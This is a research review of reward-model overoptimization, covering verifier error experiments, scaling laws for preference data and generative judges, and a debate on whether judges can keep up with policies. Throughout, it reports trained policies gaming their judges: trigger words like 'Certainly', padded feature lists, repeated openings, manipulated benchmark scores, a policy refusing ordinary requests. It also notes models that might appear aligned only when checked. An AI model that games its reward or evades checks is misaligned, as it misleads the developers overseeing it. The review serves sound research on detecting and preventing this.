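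Twelve pairings are still not enough to tell whether ranking accuracy or relative advantage better explains the final fooled fraction. There were only two policies, so a judge's relative advantage is its own log odds minus one of two constants, and the two explanations predict similar results for most pairings. The correlation with the final fooled fraction was −0.69 for ranking accuracy and −0.30 for relative advantage, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairings share judges and policies, and each had only two to four training runs.

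The pairings also barely test judges weaker than their policies, the case that concerned the DeepMind team. Only one judge, Qwen3 0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems as the policy, 58.5% compared with 61%. Its fooled fraction reached 0.98, but the comparison judge's had already reached 0.97, so there was almost no room for the smaller judge to do worse.

### Exploitation without a rise in quality

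Wang notes that his experiment does not show overoptimization in Gao's sense, where quality first improves and then declines. No pairing raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. The results therefore show how quickly and how far a policy exploits errors that the judge makes from the start, but they contain no turning point to compare with those in earlier experiments.

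Someone reading only the training logs would have concluded otherwise. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose and then fell. With the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it rose from 24% to 39%. In the four pairings he examined more closely, most of the rise came from the policy sampling less randomly. Its sampled answers moved closer to the ones that were already most likely, and the accuracy of those most likely answers did not detectably change.

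To check whether the training method, rather than the judges, had prevented improvement, Wang repeated the training with true answers as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges do seem to be the reason it had failed to improve. The smaller policy, which supplied all the results in the table, gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so even a perfect judge might not have raised its accuracy within 150 steps.

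### What the judge can solve for itself

Other evidence suggests that relative ability matters more. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which a fixed verifier, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Stronger models seem to make mistakes that are harder to spot. Nobody had trained these models against the verifier, so the difference came only from the models' ability.

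A stronger policy also makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less to exploit. Zhou expressed this as an identity. If a is the policy's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

judge's acceptance rate − a = (1 − a)·F − a·M

The judge can therefore overstate accuracy by at most 1 − a. Suppose a weak policy is 20% accurate, a strong one is 90% accurate, and the judge accepts every correct answer. With the rejection rates above, the judge overstates the weak policy's accuracy by 0.8 × 0.32, or 26 percentage points, and the strong policy's by 0.1 × 0.83, or 8 points. The judge is much more likely to accept a given mistake from the strong policy, but the strong policy makes far fewer mistakes.

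When Zhou's 4-billion-parameter policy answered without step-by-step reasoning, its judge overstated its accuracy by 74 points, close to the bound of 79. When the policy could reason and was 84% accurate, the overstatement was 9 points out of a possible 16. The bound still allows large overstatements on problems at the edge of a policy's ability, where accuracy is low however capable the policy is.

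The judge's ability matters most under Zhou's strongest defense, in which the judge first commits to its own answer. If it accepts only matching answers, it can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so F cannot exceed the judge's error rate on those problems. That rate was about 7% for Zhou's judge. When Zhou trained a policy on the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so a judge that resists exploitation does not by itself produce a better policy.

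Having a judge write its own solution first fails as a defense when the judge cannot do the task. In a coding test, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs. Writing a solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 to 23 points, but it raised the overstatement of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, from 59 to 64.

### Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection

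Of two equally accurate judges, one may accept more wrong answers while the other rejects more correct ones. In theory, this should not matter if the errors are random. If a judge accepts a fraction F of wrong answers and rejects a fraction M of correct ones, a wrong answer earns an average reward of F and a correct one earns 1 − M. Training compares answers to the same problem, so it depends on the difference, 1 − F − M. This difference is 0.6 for a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, and it is the same if the two rates are reversed.

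Experiments roughly match this but disagree on which type of error does more harm. *Checking the Checkers* describes a coding experiment in which the difference was set to 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) injected random errors on GSM8K and found that wrong rejections did more harm.

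Whether a verifier wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts answers matters much more when its errors follow a pattern that a policy can learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added such patterns to an otherwise perfect verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy learned to avoid the format and eventually reached nearly the same accuracy as with the perfect verifier. When the verifier accepted anything that contained a certain word, the result depended on the word. With "Certainly", the policy opened its responses with the word and mostly went on to reason correctly, but its accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under the perfect verifier. With "python", it wrote useless code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

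Egashira and colleagues also found that a verifier that accepted very few wrong answers at the start could still cause a collapse. The outcome in these experiments depended on whether the policy could find the pattern and whether following it interfered with solving the problem.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) tested more realistic verifier faults. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contained personal data. These features had only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could work out exactly which features had decided the outcome. An exact verifier could therefore score every explanation while a faulty one supplied the reward.

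The exact score combines precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of a complete reason that the explanation covered:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so the policy learned to cite nearly every feature. One late response named eight features when only three mattered, which gives a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1. The faulty verifier gave this response 1.00 instead of its true score of 0.55.

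Training with the exact verifier raised the true score from 0.73 to an average of 0.87. The loss in the table is how far below 0.87 the true score ended after training with each faulty verifier, averaged where there were two runs. "Wrong preferences" is how often the verifier favored the worse of two test explanations, counting a tie as half.

| Faulty verifier | Average error in its scores | Wrong preferences | Loss in true score |
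|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | Too high | 21% | 0.22 |
| Checks recall but not precision | Too high | 19% | 0.18 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | Too high | 45% | 0.16 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | Too high | 4% | 0.05 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | Too low | 8% | 0.05 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | Too low | 19% | 0.21 |
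| Misreads 30% of features at random | Too low | 35% | 0.23 |
| Uses rules with one missing | Too low | 7% | 0.01 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | Too low | 9% | 0.01 |

Arunkumar and colleagues concluded that verifiers that score too high do 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that score too low with the same tendency to prefer worse explanations. That figure depends on multiplying the rate of wrong preferences by the share of training steps that gave the policy anything to learn from. At about 40% of steps, the sufficiency check gave every response in a group the same score, so the policy learned nothing from those steps.

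Without the adjustment, the asymmetry disappears. Fitting a straight line through the origin to the same 13 runs gives a loss of about 0.60 per unit of wrong preference for verifiers that score too high and 0.76 for those that score too low. In the table, the sufficiency check and the 15% misreading had similar rates of wrong preference and harmed the policy about equally. The results support a difference in damage per useful training step, but not over a whole run.

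The two kinds of error would look different to a developer. The sufficiency check gave a score of 0.94 on held-out cases when the true score was 0.67. The verifier that misread 15% of features gave scores about 0.15 below the true ones, which would have given a developer reason to look for a problem.

The size of the damage also varied. In ten further runs with different software and base models, the sufficiency check always harmed the policy, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, and five planned attempts to explain the smaller effect failed. The language model in the last row, a version of Claude Haiku, did almost no harm in its single run, but it only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned, and a program did the rest.

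Models do not always learn to exploit a grader, even when it consistently accepts wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on code test suites that accept some wrong programs, always for the same tasks, with training on repaired versions. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left held-out accuracy almost unchanged, and the amount of wrong code that earned a reward did not grow over 800 steps.

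## September and October 2026: scaling laws for preference data and generative judges

Two papers from autumn 2026 used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues to study tasks without checkable answers. One worked out how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. The other trained policies against judges of five sizes, with and without reasoning. Its results on reasoning judges seem to contradict those of Liu and colleagues.

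### A ceiling set by the data

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias of MIT used a simplified model of the problem to derive the formula for data that Gao and colleagues had lacked.

In the model, there are a great many possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant, so p describes how much the useful responses to different prompts overlap. Before anyone knows the prompt, an annotator compares M pairs of responses and marks the better one in each. The starting policy has no information about rewards, so its responses are average. The optimized policy can use all the labels but can move only K nats of KL divergence from the starting policy. Its gain in average gold reward then satisfies

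gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling, and the proof handles them separately.

The first term comes from the KL budget. Raising the average of a normal distribution by δ standard deviations takes at least δ²/2 nats, so K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations, even when every reward is known. In the units of Gao and colleagues' laws, where σ is 1 and d is √KL, this limit is a straight line with a slope of about 1.41. It matches how gold scores rose with √KL early in their experiments.

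The second term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. Suppose that the policy knew the exact gold reward of each of these and always chose the best. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Labels that show only which response in a pair is better cannot allow the policy to do more than that. (The 1 in the formula covers cases where an average response is better than all the relevant ones.)

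With p = 1 and 10,000 comparisons, the data ceiling is √(2 log 20,001), or 4.45 standard deviations. With 1,000,000 comparisons it is 5.39, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 21%. If p is 0.01, the two ceilings are 3.26 and 4.45, because a million comparisons then give the same ceiling as 10,000 with p = 1.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that, for large M, a policy's gain can reach at least about 71% of the ceiling. Their method uses all M comparisons to compare every pair in a small set of about √(2M) responses. With 10,000 comparisons, this ranks 141 responses completely, and the policy can choose the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. If the labels are noisy, the method ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won, and the gain still grows in the same way.

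The size of the judge does not appear in the formula. In this model, a larger judge might bring a policy closer to the ceiling but could not raise it. Real judges have two advantages that the model excludes by assuming all rewards are independent and initially unknown. They start as pretrained language models, which contain a good deal of information about what people like, and they can apply what they learn about one response to similar ones.

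### How far to optimize

The two limits also suggest setting the KL budget K near log(pM). A much smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a much larger one risks overoptimization for no possible gain. The safe KL budget therefore grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. With p = 1, the limits meet at 9.9 nats for 10,000 comparisons and at 14.5 nats for a million.

Under best-of-n, KL is about log n − 1, so those extra 4.6 nats correspond to a hundred times as many samples. A developer with a hundred times as many comparisons can therefore justify drawing a hundred times as many samples, but should expect only a modest improvement. These figures do not apply directly to reinforcement learning, which uses more KL for the same gain.

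The formula describes a ceiling that stops rising once K exceeds the data term but never falls, so it does not capture the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use to show what is achievable never causes a decline either. It scores each response at its expected gold reward given the labels, so the average proxy score equals the average gold score for any policy. This equality is not guaranteed for a trained reward model, so the gold score can fall well before a policy has used all the information in the data.

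*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes a related model in which the outcome is much worse than a flat ceiling. It proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. In this model, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

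### Testing the data law

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and made 300 comparisons for each. Training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used the proxies to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score each one reached at any number of samples.

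When the labels matched the gold scores exactly, a straight line in √log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak score. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, it accounted for 95% to 96%. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a method that gives more weight to high-scoring responses, an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

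The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which fitted far worse. They distinguish √log M from log M less clearly, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better.

The law had the same form at every proxy size tested. Faster-growing curves fitted the larger proxies even less well than the smaller ones (√M accounted for 80% of the variation at 0.6 billion parameters and 72% at 4 billion), which suggests that larger proxies gained more of their benefit from the first comparisons. The experiment did not test how much a larger proxy raises the peak.

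These results support the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. None of the responses to the 128 test prompts had appeared in a comparison, so in the theoretical model the labels would have contained no information about them and the gain would have been zero. All of the measured gain came from the proxies generalizing, which the model leaves out. The researchers also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the wider variety of prompts might explain some of the improvement.

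The test reached only 8 nats. With p = 1, the data term passes 8 nats at about 1,500 comparisons, and beyond that only the KL budget should have limited the gain. But peak scores kept rising with more data, so either p was below about 0.005, or the proxies were still well below the ceiling and more data was bringing them closer to it. The test also didn't include human preferences or train a policy.

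### Larger judges for creative writing

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, released in October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained policies to write short stories. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that compared two stories and answered only "A" or "B". It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, in which the story with more votes counted as the better one, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

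The gold judge then labeled about 22,000 pairs of stories to train smaller Qwen3 judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, the researchers used supervised learning to train one judge to give only a verdict, and reinforcement learning to train another to write out its reasoning first. The reasoning judge's reward depended only on whether its verdict was right.

The researchers trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using online direct preference optimization. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and training moved the policy toward the story the judge preferred. Most runs lasted about 460 steps. Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories. The gold judge later compared these with stories from other points in training and from other runs, and the researchers converted the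 results into Elo ratings.

Policies trained with larger judges received higher ratings from the gold judge, even when the training judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the average of each run's five best ratings was 1,467 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 for 8 billion and 1,630 for 14 billion. The gains were less consistent with reasoning judges, where the average fell from 1,488 for 8 billion parameters to 1,437 for 14 billion.

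The researchers fitted a formula to all 16 combinations of policy, judge size and judge type, in which each doubling of judge size adds 136 Elo points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. A lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons, and 116 means about 66%. These gains are averages over the whole range of sizes, and answer-only judges gained less, about 90 points per doubling, from 4 to 14 billion parameters, where they were at least as large as the policy.

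For answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size added even more, 176 points. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 1,645, compared with 1,513 when the sizes were swapped. With reasoning judges, the smaller policy with the larger judge did better, reaching 1,488, compared with 1,402 for the larger policy with the smaller judge. The best way to divide a fixed number of parameters between policy and judge depended on whether the judge reasoned or only gave an answer.

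The gains from larger judges agree with the earlier results of Gao and colleagues and of Wang. However, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, some of the gains may come from resemblance to the gold judge, because it belonged to the same model family as the proxies and the largest proxy had almost half as many parameters as it did. Each combination also had only one training run.

Keeping the policy close to its starting point did not help. The training method has a coefficient that works like the weight of a KL penalty. With an answer-only judge, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122 within about 250 steps. Policies trained with a strong penalty had probably not moved far enough to benefit from the judge's feedback.

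### Higher accuracy, worse policies

At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on the fixed test set more often than the answer-only judge did, but it was usually a worse source of reward. The table shows the peak rating of the policy trained against the answer-only judge minus that of the policy trained against the reasoning judge. A negative number means the reasoning judge did better.

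| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge's lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight pairings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. Its average lead was 126 points. The intervals include uncertainty from the sample of comparisons but not variation between repeated training runs.

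Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more after their peak. By the end of training they had fallen by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for policies trained against answer-only judges. One run with a policy and a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters each shows clear overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons and use a different scale from the ones above.)

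The size of these falls is uncertain because ratings of single checkpoints are noisy. In the same run, the gold rating went from 577 at step 450 to 501 at step 460. The peak of a noisy series also tends to be partly luck, so noisier ratings make the fall from the peak look larger even if quality has not changed.

Larger policies peaked sooner against a reasoning judge. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of training, the 4B policy at about step 320, and the 8B policy at about step 130. Against an answer-only judge of the same size, the 8B policy peaked at step 450. Gao and colleagues had found that larger policies did not overoptimize sooner, but they measured optimization by KL divergence instead of training steps, and a larger policy may change more with each step.

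Additional training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 300 agreed with the gold judge more often than the version from step 250 (82.3% vs. 79.2%), but the earlier version produced the better policy.

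The fixed test set consisted of stories written by people, whereas the judges had to compare stories written by a changing policy. This difference could explain part of the reversal. In a related comparison of reward models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, was negatively correlated with how much a reward model improved a policy. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted that improvement considerably better.

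Another possible cause is that some errors affect training more than others. A wrong verdict on two nearly identical stories hardly changes the policy, while a wrong verdict that favors a distinctive habit can spread that habit to every story. The judges also influenced which pairs the policy learned from, because the researchers discarded pairs when the verdicts in the two orders canceled out. They had no measurements showing how much either effect contributed.

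### What the gold judge rewarded

The gold ratings may not reflect better stories. When the policy and the answer-only judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint had the same opening line. These stories also repeated lines more often than those from the matching run with a reasoning judge. Most users would want more varied openings, but the gold judge compared stories two at a time and could not penalize the lack of variety across the full set.

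Raychev and colleagues therefore used a different model, Qwen3-235B, to compare stories from the two kinds of training run. It chose the story from the answer-only run in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show an advantage for either kind of judge. The count was 17 of 40 when the judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion.

If the second judge had shared the gold judge's preferences, the rating gaps in these two settings would predict about 27 and 33 wins out of 40, or 60 of 80 (75%) in total. The 95% interval for the actual win rate ends at 63%. The advantage of answer-only judges therefore seems smaller, and may be absent, outside the gold judge's own ratings. The second judge used different criteria and came from the same family as all the other models, so its choices do not settle which stories were better.

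### Why the two results on reasoning judges differ

Liu and colleagues' experiment of March 2026 had favored reasoning judges. It differed from the October experiment in several ways.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Broad mix of user requests | Short stories |
| Training of reasoning judges | Copied the gold judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on verdicts only |
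| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons | Qwen3 32B, which only answers |
| Family of gold judge and proxies | Different | Same |
| Length of policy training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Higher gold scores from | Reasoning judges | Answer-only judges |

The results conflict less when the comparison is limited to judges with similar training. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also failed to prevent reward hacking when they were not trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning. Both experiments suggest that training a judge to reason using only correct verdicts does little to prevent reward hacking. They differ on whether such a judge is worse than one that does not reason, and the answer may depend on the task or the gold judge.

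One explanation is that training on verdicts alone damages a judge's reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured what share of the specific reasons given by human experts also appeared in a judge's explanation. Training on verdicts alone lowered this share from 25% to 21% overall, and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. The share of the judge's reasons that praised the chosen response without comparing it with the other one rose from 18% to 62%.

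In one of their examples, a judge reaches the right verdict for a reason that a policy could exploit. A user asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters, and both o3 and o3-mini chose the better response. According to its explanation, o3 had checked the lengths and noticed that the other response left out the product's name. o3-mini gave credit for the label "Under 100 Characters" and the use of emojis. A policy trained against a judge like o3-mini could learn to add the label and ignore the limit. *R-Align* (2026) also describes judges that choose the right response but support the choice with unsound reasoning.

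Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained a second judge whose reward depended on giving the experts' reasons as well as the right verdict. It gave 37% of the experts' reasons on the general test. They trained a policy against each judge, starting from the same model, which scored 41.1% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. The policy trained against the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%, and the policy trained against the new judge scored 69.1%. On hard prompts the gap was smaller, with 19.1% for the first policy and 21.2% for the second. In this experiment, better reasons led to a better policy even though both judges reached about the same verdict accuracy during training. But a language model graded the benchmark, and Liu and colleagues' policies had earned high scores on the same benchmark by manipulation.

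This account fits Liu and colleagues' interpretation that the gold judge's reasoning gave their judges more detailed supervision than verdicts could. Copying reasoning from just any model does not seem to be enough. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3 32B model, it agreed with their gold judge only 64.7% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the judge trained by reinforcement learning. They did not report training a policy against the imitating judge, and they could not have copied their gold judge's reasoning because it did not write any.

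The successful judges might instead have done well because they resembled their gold judge. In March both they and the gold judge reasoned, and in October both gave verdicts without reasoning. They therefore likely shared the gold judge's errors, which a policy can exploit without losing gold score. This is consistent with the March policy that refused ordinary requests, and with the October result that answer-only judges lost most of their lead when another model compared the stories.

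Raychev and colleagues suggest one way such similarity could arise. A fine-tuned judge may revert to the original model's preferences on stories unlike those in its training data. If the gold judge and the answer-only proxies all do this, they will agree for reasons unrelated to quality. The researchers proposed comparing the gold judge's verdicts with those of the original 32-billion-parameter model, on both human stories and the policies' later stories, but have not done so.

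The task may matter too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Length Scaling* that judges do worse when their style of reasoning does not suit the task. Step-by-step analysis may help a judge check whether a response follows instructions but add little when the judge is deciding which of two stories is more enjoyable.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the gold judge and the source of the reasoning independently. It would need two gold judges, one that reasons and one that only answers, to label the same pairs of responses. For each set of labels, researchers would train four proxies from the same base model:

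- one that only answers
- one that reasons and has learned from verdicts alone
- one that has copied the reasoning of the gold judge that reasons
- one that has copied the reasoning of an unrelated model

For the last two, they would keep only reasoning that reaches the labeled verdict. They would then use every proxy to train the same policy with the same algorithm, on both stories and ordinary requests. Both gold judges and human readers would rate the responses throughout training.

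If similarity to the gold judge explains the results, the best proxy should change when the gold judge changes, and human readers should not see the same advantage. If sound reasoning explains them, both proxies that copied reasoning should train better policies than the one that learned only from verdicts, according to both gold judges and the human readers. If only the proxy that copied the gold judge's reasoning does well, and only in that gold judge's ratings, the most likely explanation is that it copied the judge's errors along with the reasoning.

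## The argument over whether the worry has eased, to December 2026

Researchers who accept the same experimental results still disagree about what the results imply for more capable models. Some expect judges to improve fast enough to train each new generation of policies, while others expect policies to find a judge's errors faster than developers can correct them.

### The classical worry

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the older form of the worry. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains that the term combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimated value to be overestimated. A system that optimizes a proxy U for a true value V will select for cases where U exceeds V, even if nothing in the system aims to deceive anyone.

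*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a related result by Skalse and colleagues (2022). Under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The result shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training will reach them.

Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) applied the worry to learned judges in *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*. They distinguished the main system, which developers want to align, from a helper system that trains or checks it. For reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, they rated the main system's ability to exploit the helper medium, its incentive high and the overall risk high. For imitation learning, where a model copies demonstrations, they rated the ability medium, the incentive low and the overall risk low to medium.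 These ratings are subjective, but the higher risk for reinforcement learning comes from the incentive, since the ability is rated the same. A policy does not need unusual ability to exploit a judge if every training step rewards it for doing so.

Gleave and colleagues drew their main evidence from Go. They had trained an adversary against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games. A later version won 76% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than the 2,048 at which it is already strongly superhuman. Gleave and colleagues acknowledged that results in Go might not carry over to other settings and that more capable systems are often more robust, but they doubted that capability alone would be enough.

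### Larger judges, larger policies

The argument that scale eases the worry starts from Gao and colleagues' finding that true performance peaks later and higher with larger reward models. One commenter on *The Sweet Lesson*, an essay about AI safety and computing power, cited that finding as evidence that training on human feedback improves with compute when the policy stays the same size.

Developers rarely keep the policy the same size, and they also train for longer. OpenAI's charts show reinforcement learning extending about ten times further for o3 than for o1. The evidence supports concern about longer training more than concern about larger policies. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize sooner in KL, and Wang's larger policy did not fool its judges more than the smaller one did. Only Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier, and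 they measured this in training steps.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argued in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. If so, a judge can supervise a policy that is better at the task than the judge is, which is another reason to expect judges to keep up. The argument is most convincing for ordinary attempts at a task. But a policy in training produces more and more of whatever the judge overrates, so the judge increasingly has to evaluate the cases that are hardest for it.

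Such a judge can be right on average and still fail on the outputs that optimization produces. Gleave and colleagues pointed to a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classifiers. In 2022, the method with the best guaranteed robustness reached only 84% accuracy on normal images, a level that less robust models had reached four years earlier. They inferred that the most capable systems at any given time may be especially vulnerable. Language models do not show such a simple trade-off, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment the judge with the highest static agreement still failed to prevent reward hacking.

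*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* argues that safety problems closely correlated with capability will shrink as models improve, and that safety researchers should work on the others. Overoptimization belongs partly in each group, because a more capable judge tends to be more accurate on ordinary responses, but its resistance to optimization that seeks out its errors improves less reliably.

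### Stopping before the damage

Optimists can also point out that real training stops well short of the extremes reached in some experiments. Stiennon and colleagues kept their final policies far closer to the starting point than their most heavily optimized test policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar precaution in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its first widely used reasoning model. The last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

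Developers need to know when quality has peaked to stop optimizing at the right time, but the judge's own score does not show this. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* notes that the decline appears in separate evaluations, which gives developers some warning. However, those evaluations work best on tasks with checkable answers, where a learned judge is least needed.

Stopping early means giving up whatever further training could have achieved. On tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps, supplemented it with human-written examples, and called larger-scale training an open challenge. This shows that a developer can manage overoptimization at a modest level of optimization, but it doesn't show that the problem has gone away.

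### Refreshing the judge

Gleave and colleagues accepted that updating a judge during training is a major advantage, as long as people recognize each exploit and respond in time. Training may expose new errors in the judge faster than people can label them, or it may produce a policy whose outputs fool the people too.

The resources needed to retrain reward models are a further obstacle, and are partly why DeepSeek abandoned rewards for individual reasoning steps. Its researchers, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), wrote that such a model-based reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining pipeline.

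Frequent updates do not help if each new version of the judge makes the same mistakes. *RLVP* (2026) tested the most frequent updating possible by having the policy act as its own critic and check its behavior for rule violations. The critic caught every violation but raised false alarms about 6% of the time. On tasks where every attempt failed, training with the critic did not help, while training with a simple program that checked the same rule worked in every run. A frozen copy of the critic failed in the same way, so the paper attributes the failure to the false alarms rather than to changes in the critic.

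Developers may also update the wrong part of a judge. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) warns against using an overall result to decide how to maintain one component of a verifier. For example, a medical policy's total score might rise because the policy now explains diagnoses better, even though the component that checks for warning signs has begun to accept vague advice. A developer who looks only at the total would leave that component unchanged.

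Rubric criteria can also stop being useful as the policy changes. The same paper cites a project called POW3R, in which 17–26% of rubric criteria were saturated (every response met them) and 20–33% were dead (no response did) under the current policy. Such criteria cannot help the policy learn which of its responses is better, so refreshing a rubric judge can mean writing new criteria as well as correcting its verdicts.

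### Safety methods that improve with compute

*The Sweet Lesson* argues that solutions to AI safety should improve as developers spend more compute on them. Its examples include debate between AI systems, where a longer, deeper debate should make a judge more confident of the outcome, and a guardrail model whose risk estimates become more accurate the longer it runs.

The essay adds the condition that the result of each method with unlimited resources must itself be safe. A reward model trained on human preferences does not clearly meet that condition, because with unlimited resources it would also reproduce the labelers' mistakes. In the comments, another reader distinguished extending human oversight to systems more capable than humans from turning compute into better alignment. Many methods aim at both, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

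Stephen McAleer, an AI safety researcher, drew the stronger conclusion that alignment methods must scale with the compute developers use for reinforcement learning. He made this argument in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk that Noam Brown gave on his behalf. McAleer considered monitoring by simpler models inadequate, because an advanced model might appear aligned only when it expected to be checked. Among other things, he proposed training powerful agents against each other, some to deceive and others to detect the deception. Brown told the audience that he disagreed with parts of the talk.

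More compute does not remove errors that the judges share. Gleave and colleagues recommended several independent helpers of different kinds, so that at least one might give a warning if the main system exploited the others. They did not think a group of similar models would be enough, because attacks often transfer. The attack on KataGo transferred only weakly at first, winning about 3% of games against two other Go programs. But a Go player on the team adapted the strategy after a few games and then frequently beat one of them. A policy can also produce a transferable exploit without deliberate adaptation, as in the March 2026 case where the gold judge rewarded invented rules.

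### The condition that decides the argument

Both sides could accept all of these points and still disagree, because the outcome depends on two growth rates. Let B be the amount of optimization a judge can bear before true quality starts to fall, and let A be the amount a developer applies. Training avoids overoptimization as long as A stays below B. Now suppose that A grows by a factor a with each generation of models and B by a factor b. If b is at least as large as a, a judge that is good enough today will have successors that are good enough too. If b is smaller, A overtakes B after this many generations:

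log(B₀/A₀) / log(a/b)

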